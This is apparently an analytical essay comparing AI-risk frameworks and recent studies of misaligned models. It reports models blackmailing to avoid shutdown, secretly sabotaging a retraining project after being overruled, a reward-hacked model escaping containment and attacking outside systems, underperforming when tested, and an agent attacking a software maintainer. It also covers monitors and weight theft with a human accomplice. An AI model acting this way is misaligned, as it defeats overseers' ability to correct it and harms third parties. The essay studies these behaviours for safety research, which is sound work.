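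The repository works better as a checklist for finding what a single list leaves out. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers them all. Risks from interactions between several AI systems appear in only 7% of the documents, but the researchers suggest that future frameworks may need to pay them more attention as such interactions increase.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

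Leading developers sort risks by what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how each company plans to manage risks as its models improve. The frameworks typically set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Google's April 2026 framework comes closer to identifying the cause of harm, because it has separate thresholds for misuse and misalignment.

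Sorting by capability lets a company prepare without first deciding who or what would cause the harm. A model skilled at finding software flaws could help a criminal attack a hospital or use the same skill to escape from its developer's servers. Either possibility is a reason to guard the model closely. The MIT repository has a similar category for dangerous capabilities, and notes that the harm could come from malicious people, misaligned systems or system failures.

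A capability threshold tests only part of Carlsmith's first premise. It can show that a model already has an advanced ability that brings real power, such as hacking or scientific research. APS systems must also plan and understand their strategic situation, so a test of weapons knowledge alone wouldn't identify one. Most leading companies now also evaluate new models for abilities relevant to loss of control, including acting autonomously and recognising a test. A result below every threshold is evidence about today's systems, but only weak evidence of what will be feasible by 2070.

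The thresholds don't test the other premises. A company's decision to build a model may reflect the incentives in premise 2, but a threshold doesn't measure them. Testing premise 3 would require comparing the difficulty of building safe and unsafe systems, which a threshold doesn't do either. Premise 4 depends on how models behave once deployed, and a model can reach a threshold for cyberattacks without ever seeking power. Premises 5 and 6 depend on whether people contain the damage and what they lose if they don't. The safeguards that a threshold calls for may make premise 5 less likely to come true, but they don't test it.

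In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards before they knew whether the models had crossed a risk threshold, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the safeguards alone do not prove that a model has a dangerous ability. Tests can also understate a model's ability if it detects that it is being tested and performs below its real level.

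The EU Code uses a similar method but requires more. Each signatory's framework must describe levels of risk and the safeguards needed at each one, and estimate when the signatory's models will pass the highest level they have reached so far. Signatories should also consider a model's propensities and surroundings, not just its capabilities. A developer following the Code should therefore ask whether a capable model tends to seek power, which a threshold based only on capabilities would not address.

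### Shared dangers and missing duties

The lists overlap most on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A framework from Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI, which the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025, sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. DeepMind divided them similarly in 2025, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a separate research priority.

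The lists agree much less on diffuse harms, for which no single company or model is clearly responsible. The 2026 report includes effects on employment, for example, but the evidence it cites is mixed. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, while other research found declining employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Bengio and colleagues describe these effects for policymakers, but their report does not require anyone to prevent them.

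The Code comes closer to imposing one. Its examples include economic security and the concentration of power, and it counts interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. A signatory therefore can't ignore such harms altogether, but it has to act on them only if it identifies them as systemic risks of its own model and finds them unacceptable. By contrast, it must always assess the four specified risks.

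Developers could follow this process without noticing the production web. Each might correctly conclude that its management software adds only slightly to companies' dependence on AI, and that withholding it would make little difference because rivals sell similar software. The Code requires assessments of particular models, so no developer has to assess their combined effect. Critch and Russell propose institutions to monitor how the world's automated systems interact, which would include assessing that effect.

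## From power-seeking to misalignment in general

Carlsmith's argument covers only misaligned behaviour that involves power-seeking. Later frameworks dropped that condition. The EU Code treats power-seeking as one warning sign among many, and many of the later frameworks' examples of misalignment don't involve it. This has made evidence of misalignment much easier to find, but it is now harder to say what that evidence implies about catastrophe.

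### Three notions of misbehaviour

Carlsmith uses the narrowest notion, which covers only a system's unintended efforts to gain and maintain power because its objectives are flawed. His examples include hacking, breaking out of a contained environment, making backup copies, resisting retraining, influencing politics and making people more reliant on the system. Such behaviour doesn't have to do much harm. For example, a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still takes instructions could count.

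*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race between companies or countries, organisational risks such as poor safety practices, and "rogue AIs", meaning systems that pursue goals against human interests. The paper describes power-seeking as one of four ways people could lose control of such systems, along with proxy gaming, goal drift and deception.

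DeepMind's 2025 definition of misalignment covers harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, with "knowingly" used in a broad sense. The definition doesn't require a loss of control.

Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of hospital budgets and rewards it for short waiting lists. The system shortens the lists by making them harder to join. It already has the authority to do this, and it neither seeks more nor resists correction. But after ten years the hospitals have no staff who can do its job, and the government can't easily take the job back. This fits the rogue-AI category, because the system is gaming its measure of success and people have lost control, but it isn't power-seeking.

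DeepMind's example of a program that unfairly rejects loan applicants from a minority group fits only the broadest notion of misalignment. The bank can still withdraw the program, so nobody has lost control of it.

| Case | Unintended power-seeking | Rogue AI | DeepMind's misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system copies itself to outside servers, resists shutdown and does great damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
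| The hospital system | No | Yes | Yes |
| The loan program | No | No | Yes |
| A system makes an unauthorised backup of itself and harms nobody | Yes | Unclear | No |

The last case shows that the notions are not strictly nested. DeepMind's definition is otherwise the widest, but it requires harm and Carlsmith's doesn't, so DeepMind's excludes a harmless backup. This exclusion is a slight weakness in a framework meant to catch problems early.

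### Proxy gaming and goal drift

In proxy gaming, a system does well on a measure of what people want without providing what they want. The 2023 overview gives an example from Hanoi in 1902, when French officials offered a reward for each rat's tail. Residents cut off the tails and let the rats live, perhaps so that they would breed. Recommendation programs on social media have a similar fault if they choose enraging content because it keeps people watching.

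People can't always fix this by choosing a better measure, because much of what they value is hard to specify and they can't watch everything a system does. A more capable system may be better at finding ways to score well on the measure without achieving the goal. Hadshar describes an experiment in which, when the reward was wrong, more capable agents departed further from the intended goal than less capable ones. The departure was sometimes sudden, which would make it hard to predict from earlier behaviour.

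In goal drift, a system starts with acceptable goals and later acquires different ones. One mechanism is "intrinsification", in which something a system wanted as a means becomes an end. People often want money at first for what it buys and later for its own sake. An AI system that repeatedly found computing power useful might come to value it in the same way, a case that Carlsmith's argument leaves out. The goals of a whole population of systems could also drift if the systems imitated one another, or if companies kept copying whichever systems competed best. The overview calls its discussion of goal drift its most speculative, and the evidence it gives comes mainly from people and societies.

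Deception can serve a bid for power, but it can also serve minor goals unrelated to power. In one experiment, researchers used a camera to judge whether a robot arm had grasped a ball. The arm learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

### The case for a wider notion

Waiting for a clear bid for power is risky, because once a system is capable enough to make a serious attempt, people may not get another chance to correct it. Flattery, cheating on tests and other kinds of proxy gaming appear in much weaker systems, where researchers can study them and test remedies. They may also be early stages of the same problem. The DeepMind plan cites an experiment in which models first had opportunities for minor cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and some went on to tamper with the code that determined their reward.

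The second argument is that a system may not need to seek power, because people will give it plenty. The 2023 overview describes a future in which people gradually cede control to groups of AI systems, which begin to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later. Carlsmith's comparison with radioactive contamination is less reassuring here, since contamination could do enormous damage without trying to spread if people had put a reactor in the middle of every city. The overview therefore advises against using AI where shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, such as in critical infrastructure.

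A flawed objective is also often hard to tell from other faults, as Carlsmith accepted. He suggested that if the distinction became a problem, researchers could stop talking about alignment and study unintended behaviour, or simply catastrophic behaviour "whatever its source". DeepMind's definition moves partly in this direction, since it doesn't require showing that a system has a goal.

### The missing account of scale

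In the power-seeking argument, a local failure could become a global one because a system could use the power it had gained to get more and to resist correction. A loan program with a biased model doesn't seek more power or resist correction. It may do harm for years, but only if nobody stops it.

Carlsmith considered defining the problem as catastrophic behaviour but found the term too broad, because not all such behaviour "scales in the problematic way power-seeking does". He also found it too narrow, because some power-seeking matters even though it isn't catastrophic on its own, for instance when many systems each take a little power.

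The 2023 overview introduces power-seeking by acknowledging that an agent with an unintended goal would not necessarily be a problem as long as people had enough power to prevent its harmful actions. So proxy gaming and goal drift explain why a system might have an unintended goal, but not how it would get the power to do catastrophic harm.

One possible answer is that a company may run millions of copies of the same model, so a flaw that does little harm in one conversation could do a great deal in total. But a flaw shared by so many copies is also easier to notice, and the company can correct every copy at once.

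Dependence on the system is a stronger answer. In the hospital example, the government may know exactly what has gone wrong, but switching the system off would leave patients without care. Competition can have a similar effect if a company knows its system is gaming a measure but would lose customers by withdrawing the system.

These are reasonable accounts of how harm could grow and persist without power-seeking. However, they depend on how people use AI, which the frameworks mostly discuss under other headings (the AI race in the 2023 overview and structural risks in DeepMind's plan). Misalignment in the wide sense therefore leads to catastrophe only if people also use AI in certain ways, and the probability that they will matters just as much.

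Hadshar identifies a further difficulty, which is that a badly specified goal would cause large-scale harm only if it looked good enough for people to deploy the system where the stakes are high, and then diverged extremely from what they wanted. Most faults would probably be either obvious enough to prevent deployment or too slight to do extreme damage. Power-seeking is one reason a system might meet both conditions, since a planner with a bad goal could behave well until it had more freedom because doing so would serve that goal.

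A defender of the wide notion can reply that this is a demanding standard for a safety programme. A developer doesn't need to know how flattery could end in catastrophe before it tries to train flattery out of a model. That seems right for engineering, but it doesn't justify inferring a high existential risk from the fact that a model is misaligned.

Carlsmith's later work pays more attention to what has to be true before a misaligned system seeks power. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out three prerequisites. The system must be an agent that can plan strategically, its motivations must extend over long periods, and its incentives must make power-seeking its most rational choice. Carlsmith expects the first two by default. The third depends partly on how easy a takeover would be and how well people can control the system. A system that could take over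 very easily would have little to fear from failure, while a weaker one with the same goals might do better by cooperating.

Another of his essays, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, counts a system as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. The hospital system would not qualify, however much power it ended up with. Carlsmith was therefore making the conditions for his own concept more explicit while other frameworks were widening theirs. On his account, a takeover requires more than a bad motive, so an experiment that finds one has tested only some of the requirements.

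### When a narrow fault spreads

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects. Some gave malicious advice or asserted that humans should be enslaved. The effect, now called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen models.

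A later paper, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), reports a similar case in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then tried to repair the model by pushing its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which they had found in the original version. Two variants of this method raised the model's score on one honesty test to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above where it started, but reduced the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

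The damage also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning partly brings out differences that the model already had. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case of better alignment at similar or lower error on the training task.

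These experiments support DeepMind's wide notion of misalignment because the harmful answers come from something inside the model and its developers would not endorse them. They provide much less evidence about rogue AI and almost none about power-seeking, because the model produced statements that humans should be enslaved but took no action to enslave them. The researchers chose the harmful data themselves, so the results show how a fault could spread once it is present, but not how often ordinary training would introduce one.

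### When training rewards cheating

Reward hacking is proxy gaming during training, in which a model gets its reward by cheating on a task. Its effects are more relevant to power-seeking, because the models in these experiments take actions as well as answer questions. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. The environments came from real production training, and the researchers think the result plausibly shows what could happen to a developer that made little effort to prevent cheating.

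In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model, called Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it did this even after describing its target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, the program that scored its work. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

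Yet the model seemed aligned when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the current task.

Hacker-Opus is a very strong example of misalignment in DeepMind's sense and of proxy gaming. Whether it also supports the narrower notion of power-seeking depends on how one reads Carlsmith's phrase "gain and maintain". Hacking and breaking out of containment are both on his list of examples, and Hacker-Opus did both as a means to something else, as instrumental convergence predicts. It gained power but showed no sign of wanting to keep it after the task was over, and Carlsmith's account of scale depends heavily on AIs keeping power. Still, a model willing to attack strangers' computers for one answer key could do serious damage without any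 long-term plan.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports less severe effects. Its model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, which rewards a model for its results. The model sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned, and its behaviour generalised very little beyond seeking success or reward where that was fairly easy. The two results are more alike than they first seem, because both models misbehaved in pursuit of reward and differed mainly in how far they would go.

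### Agents that disagree with their instructions

Some experiments give an agent a reason to oppose the people it works for. Aengus Lynch and others reported in 2025 that models in simulations would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. This behaviour is close to the narrow notion, because self-preservation is a standard example of an instrumental goal. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing it in the original tests.

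The follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), gave an agent a role in a fictional research project at an AI company. The project was about to train a model in a way that might remove the model's ability to report on itself. The agent had objected, and the project's leader had overruled it. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another model judged the transcripts.

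| Model | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorised intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

None of the ten models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 sabotaged the project secretly. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models, because they had searched for a scenario that produced misbehaviour and adjusted it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and an earlier Claude model. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output included a remark that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the project secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the remark made little difference, but there were too few runs to draw a firm conclusion.

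The secret sabotage clearly meets DeepMind's definition, assuming Google didn't want it. It also comes close to meeting Carlsmith's, since resisting attempts to retrain a system is one of his examples. But the agent used permissions it already had to protect a model from one particular change, and it didn't try to get more permissions. In the run Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it admitted what it had done when the project's leader asked direct questions.

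Another scenario shows how much the wide notion of misalignment depends on what the developer wants. A fictional company founder asked GPT-5.5 to help him mislead investors about a payment to himself. In one run, the model sent the misleading notices and removed the payment from a file. In another, it first helped him, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors after he told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues classify helping with the fraud as harmful compliance, which is closer to what DeepMind calls misuse. Many people would think better of the agent that warned the investors. Its warning went against the user's orders, but it would be misaligned in DeepMind's sense only if it caused harm that the developer would not endorse.

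### A wrong goal or no consistent goal

All three notions suggest that a failing system is in some sense heading in the wrong direction. It might instead have no steady direction at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models on the same tasks many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

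Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from run to run. Suppose a pump is meant to deliver 100 litres. A pump that always delivers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A pump that delivers 90 or 110 with equal probability has the same squared error, but its average is correct, so all the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. The errors of a system with a stable wrong goal should come mainly from bias, like the first pump's.

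Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Differences in question difficulty don't fully explain this, because long answers to the same science question were more incoherent than short ones, though about equally accurate.

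Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate exercise, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their inconsistent error (variance).

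Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would make both power-seeking and rogue AI less likely. Many such accidents might not be misalignment in DeepMind's sense, because a random error is more like a mistake than knowingly causing harm.

They acknowledge an important limit to this conclusion. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believed that training had not meaningfully rewarded the models for the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more accurately. Hacker-Opus illustrates this concern. The models they tested also came out in the first half of 2025, and later agents can work on much longer tasks.

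The measure also compares whole runs with one another, so it can miss a coherent plan that a system follows only occasionally. Kimi K2.6 secretly sabotaged the fictional project in 1 run out of 20. If sabotage counts as 1 and anything else as 0, its error is 0.05, of which bias² accounts for 0.0025 and variance for 0.0475. Its error-incoherence is therefore 95%, even if every step in that one run served the same purpose. By the same calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 45%. For ordinary mistakes, a high score is reassuring because people can run the system several times and combine the answers. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers combined. But combining runs can't undo irreversible harm, and a bid for power might need to succeed only once.

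### Behaviour in use

Constructed tests can show what a model is capable of doing, but they are weak evidence of how often models do it in ordinary use. Evidence from ordinary use is less dramatic and harder to count. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that aim to appear successful and often barely seem to try on work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. These are a practitioner's impressions, without a control group, but they are consistent with training that rewards work for looking good. They support the wide notion of misalignment and give no sign of power-seeking.

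A few cases are more serious. Lynch and colleagues mention a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used software library, who rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The 2026 break-ins during security tests fall between testing and use, because the tests were artificial but the agents entered real systems. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to such incidents.

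The break-ins also weaken the argument that broad misalignment is easy to catch early. Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for the behaviour. It was also very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. Testers may therefore be able to detect misconduct before a model makes any bid for power, but only if they think of the right situation to test.

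The milder fault could still matter a great deal. DeepMind hopes that aligned AI systems will help align their more capable successors, but much of this alignment research would be hard to check. If the systems produced research that merely looked convincing, developers might rely on it and trust a dangerous successor. The first systems would then have made it easier for a later one to seek power, even though they sought none themselves.

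## Risks that cross categories and remedies that conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues use a short story to show how their four sources of risk increase one another. A company racing to release an AI system before its rivals saves money on information security. Somebody leaks the system, and a person who wants to do harm obtains and uses it. The AI race increases organisational risk, which makes malicious use more likely.

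Which source gets the blame depends on where an investigator starts:

| Question | Answer | Source of risk | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the harm? | A malicious user | Malicious use | Restrict access to dangerous models |
| How did that person get the system? | The company failed to protect it | Organisational risks | Improve information security |
| Why was security poor? | The company was trying to keep up with its rivals | AI race | Regulate safety and coordinate between countries |

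All three answers are correct, and any of the three remedies might have prevented the harm. But if the incident is filed in a database only under malicious use, readers will underestimate the danger of racing.

The causes can also form a loop. In another of the paper's examples, a research team under pressure from a race has poor safety practices and mistakes progress in general abilities for progress in safety. AI systems then improve faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control them and puts more pressure on rivals. Eventually somebody releases a powerful system and people lose control of it. Because the race is both a cause and a result, the sequence has no first cause.

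A military arms race could also make AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous. Even if this didn't make a loss of control more likely, it would make one deadlier. In Carlsmith's terms, a misaligned system that starts out with weapons already has some of the power it would otherwise have to seek.

Malicious use can also produce a rogue AI. Someone who wants to do harm may give a system ambitious goals and very little supervision, and Hendrycks and colleagues think power-seeking is especially likely under those conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that misuse can make a system misaligned by corrupting its training.

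Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from such connections that reducing existential risk now requires broad measures against ordinary harms, competition and carelessness, as well as targeted research on controlling AI. How much a broad measure would help depends on how strong the links are, which hypothetical stories can't establish. For example, a slower race would probably reduce leaks, but it wouldn't stop them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all had severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

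### A misaligned system with an accomplice

In an example from Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights from the company. The theft may look just like the leak in the first story, but it involves both misalignment and misuse.

The plan would still apply each area's remedies separately. Its researchers expect this to remain productive in mixed cases, though they say future work should consider defences specific to combinations. Their expectation seems reasonable, because the plot fails if the developer stops either partner. Limits on who can access the weights might stop the person, and a monitor on the system's messages might catch the recruitment.

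A remedy aimed at either the human or the model works less well if it relies on the other being honest. A monitor is of little use if the employee who reads its alerts is helping the model. A rule that two employees must approve any access to the weights won't help much if both take advice from the system that is trying to escape. A developer could test its defences against a human thief, then against a model acting alone, and still miss weaknesses that appear only when the two work together.

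### How alignment could make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that remedies for misalignment can make misuse worse, whereas the remedies in DeepMind's example may leave a gap but don't work against each other. They consider a future AGI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. It may take power for its own ends if it is misaligned, but if it does what its operators want, they have that power instead, and plausibly no human can be trusted with it. A would-be dictator needs a system that will carry out a long plan reliably, which a badly misaligned system would not do. Catastrophic misuse of AGI therefore seems to require at least partly successful alignment.

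The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that this follows from the meaning of "aligned", since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because it matters whose goals the system is aligned with. In their view, the people at risk are those whose interests the system doesn't take into account, and a system aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would leave none of them out.

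Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out a tyrant's plans. (The reverse is possible too, and worse: a system might be reliable enough for one catastrophic attack while remaining almost as likely to take over.)

A dynamically aligned system adopts its owners' new goals when they change their minds, while a statically aligned one keeps their original goals. If a decent government later became tyrannical, it could redirect a dynamically aligned system but might be unable to redirect a static one. However, a static system also becomes misaligned when its owners change their minds for good reasons.

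So the trade-off isn't necessary in principle, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. One is learning from feedback, in which people or another AI system rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers that score well. Companies usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. Harmlessness training teaches it to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts that exploit conflicts between the three aims, and a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. A model that had never learned to be helpful or honest would arguably be much less dangerous, even without harmlessness training. Constitutional AI is a version of the technique in which an AI system supplies the ratings, and its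 developers acknowledged that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, as in the attempt to repair a misaligned Llama model by pushing it towards honesty. The same method can also make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's internals, so for now only the developer can use it, unless the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them.

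The conflict is most direct for corrigibility, which means a system accepts outside correction. Corrigibility would remove much of Carlsmith's worry about systems that resist shutdown or retraining. But if people can change a system's goals, the wrong people can too, and they could then use it for almost anything.

The best reply is that alignment, as companies practise it, already includes resisting misuse. GPT-4, for example, would refuse some harmful requests even from its own designers. A highly capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse should usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung largely accept this but doubt that developers will reliably build such an agent. Training might make a system controllable enough to carry out harmful plans but not robust enough to refuse them. Customers also tend to want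 an assistant that does as they ask.

The reply raises a further problem, because a system that reliably refuses bad orders has to judge which orders are bad and keep refusing when a malicious owner tries to retrain it. If it judges wrongly, well-meaning owners will have the same difficulty correcting it, which is very close to the problem Carlsmith started with.

Making a system less agentic involves a similar trade-off. A tool that doesn't pursue goals of its own is less likely to seek power, but it also can't set out to resist a criminal who uses it.

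Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe their conclusion as necessarily speculative, and the evidence they cite gives little indication of the size of the effect. Two 2024 studies compared plans for biological attacks made by people who had only the internet with plans made by people who also had a language model, and found no significant difference in viability. The paper cites documents published by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 as evidence that newer models help more. But such studies measure how much a model helps an attacker, not how much of that help is due to alignment. The paper doesn't recommend giving up on alignment, which may be worth having even if it does increase misuse.

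Some measures should reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest easing competition between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm. Easing competition would also help in the story of the leaked system. DeepMind's plan leaves easing competition to governance.

Among technical measures, they favour work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. This could stop users from using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards, without giving anyone finer control over the model. But a robust model with bad goals would be harder to redirect.

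Publishing a model's weights lets more people misuse the model, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps powerful AI from belonging to only a few companies.

### Why the six premises hide the trade-off

If developers can easily build aligned systems, premise 3 of Carlsmith's argument is false and the argument no longer supports a prediction of catastrophe, whatever people do with their obedient systems.

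Suppose new alignment methods cut the probability of premise 3 from Carlsmith's 40% to 20%, and his other figures stay the same. His total falls from 5.1% to about 2.6%. Suppose the same methods also raise the chance that somebody uses obedient AI to set up a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5% (the 2% and 5% are invented). The sum of the two risks rises slightly, from about 7.1% to 7.6%, but Carlsmith's calculation shows only the improvement. This follows from his choice of subject and doesn't make any of his premises less plausible.

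A list of risks can include both dangers, but readers may still miss the conflict between their remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI-backed dictatorship under malicious use and misaligned systems under rogue AIs, and recommend remedies for each separately. In the section on rogue AIs, they recommend research on representation engineering without connecting it to the danger of misuse. When they discuss connections between the four sources of risk, all their examples are of risks that make each other worse.

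A second conflict falls within the malicious use category. The paper recommends "carefully targeted surveillance" against terrorists, but it also warns about mass surveillance by governments as a malicious use. Finding such conflicts requires checking how each remedy affects the other listed risks.

### Models of interacting risks

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) criticises current methods for often analysing each path to harm separately, and proposes network models that can analyse several together. A common choice is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a simple example linking misalignment, insufficient testing and hostile attacks to harmful outcomes.

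A network for the leaked system would have arrows from racing to poor security, from poor security to the leak, and from the leak to malicious use. To do more than restate the story, it would also need the probability of poor security with a race and without one. The difference between those probabilities would indicate how much slowing the race might help, provided that nothing else explained it.

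It is hard to supply all the probabilities a large network needs. If each cause is either present or absent, a harm with three causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, unless the modeller makes simplifying assumptions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists both the number of probabilities and the computing required as limits on such networks. For events that have never happened, most of the probabilities would have to come from expert judgement.

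*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) avoids this difficulty by assigning no probabilities to existential outcomes. Its model has one variable for how misaligned an autonomous system is and another for how severe human misuse is. It also measures the gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Misalignment and misuse are separate variables in the model, so it could represent an alignment technique that lowers one and raises the other, but not whether that trade-off was worthwhile.

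### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how quickly a catastrophe would happen. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions interact and gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

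Her main example of accumulation is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

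Kasirzadeh identifies three differences between the paths. A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system, reaches every important part of society and accelerates unchecked, while an accumulating one starts with many ordinary systems, spreads through particular sectors and wears down society's ability to recover.

The story makes it plausible that earlier damage could turn a bad shock into a much worse one. It gives less support to the claim that a modest disturbance would be enough, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. It is also hard to show that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly disruption spread during Covid-19. The pandemic is good evidence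 that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that its damage would be permanent. She acknowledges that researchers still have to build dynamic models of the process and test them against history.

Kasirzadeh cites Carlsmith as an example of the decisive view, which doesn't quite fit. He assumes neither a sudden jump in AI abilities nor a single dominant system. Speed and power-seeking are separate questions:

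| | AI systems seek power | AI systems don't seek power |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | One system takes over within days | A terrorist releases a virus designed with AI |
| Gradual | Thousands of systems each take a little power over decades | Distrust and unemployment weaken society until a shock brings it down |

Carlsmith's argument covers the left-hand column if the designers didn't intend the power-seeking. Kasirzadeh mainly adds the lower right-hand case, which the production web also resembles for most of its course.

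In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios for leaving out how people would respond. One is Kasirzadeh's account, and the other is a related one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. He objects that feedback in both accounts only makes things worse. Historically, people have organised, fought over new technologies and changed their course. They also act on what they expect to happen, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

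This objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and mentions feedback that contains a crisis. But it applies to much of her account. For instance, she describes governments increasing surveillance when citizens resist it. Jedlička's argument is a good reason to doubt any smooth slide into catastrophe, but a weaker reason to expect safety, since the conflicts he predicts could themselves do great damage.

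Gradual harm is also easier to overlook. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm can build up through repeated use even if no single event clearly breaks a rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, but lists only the sudden kind among the risks that leading developers typically assess.

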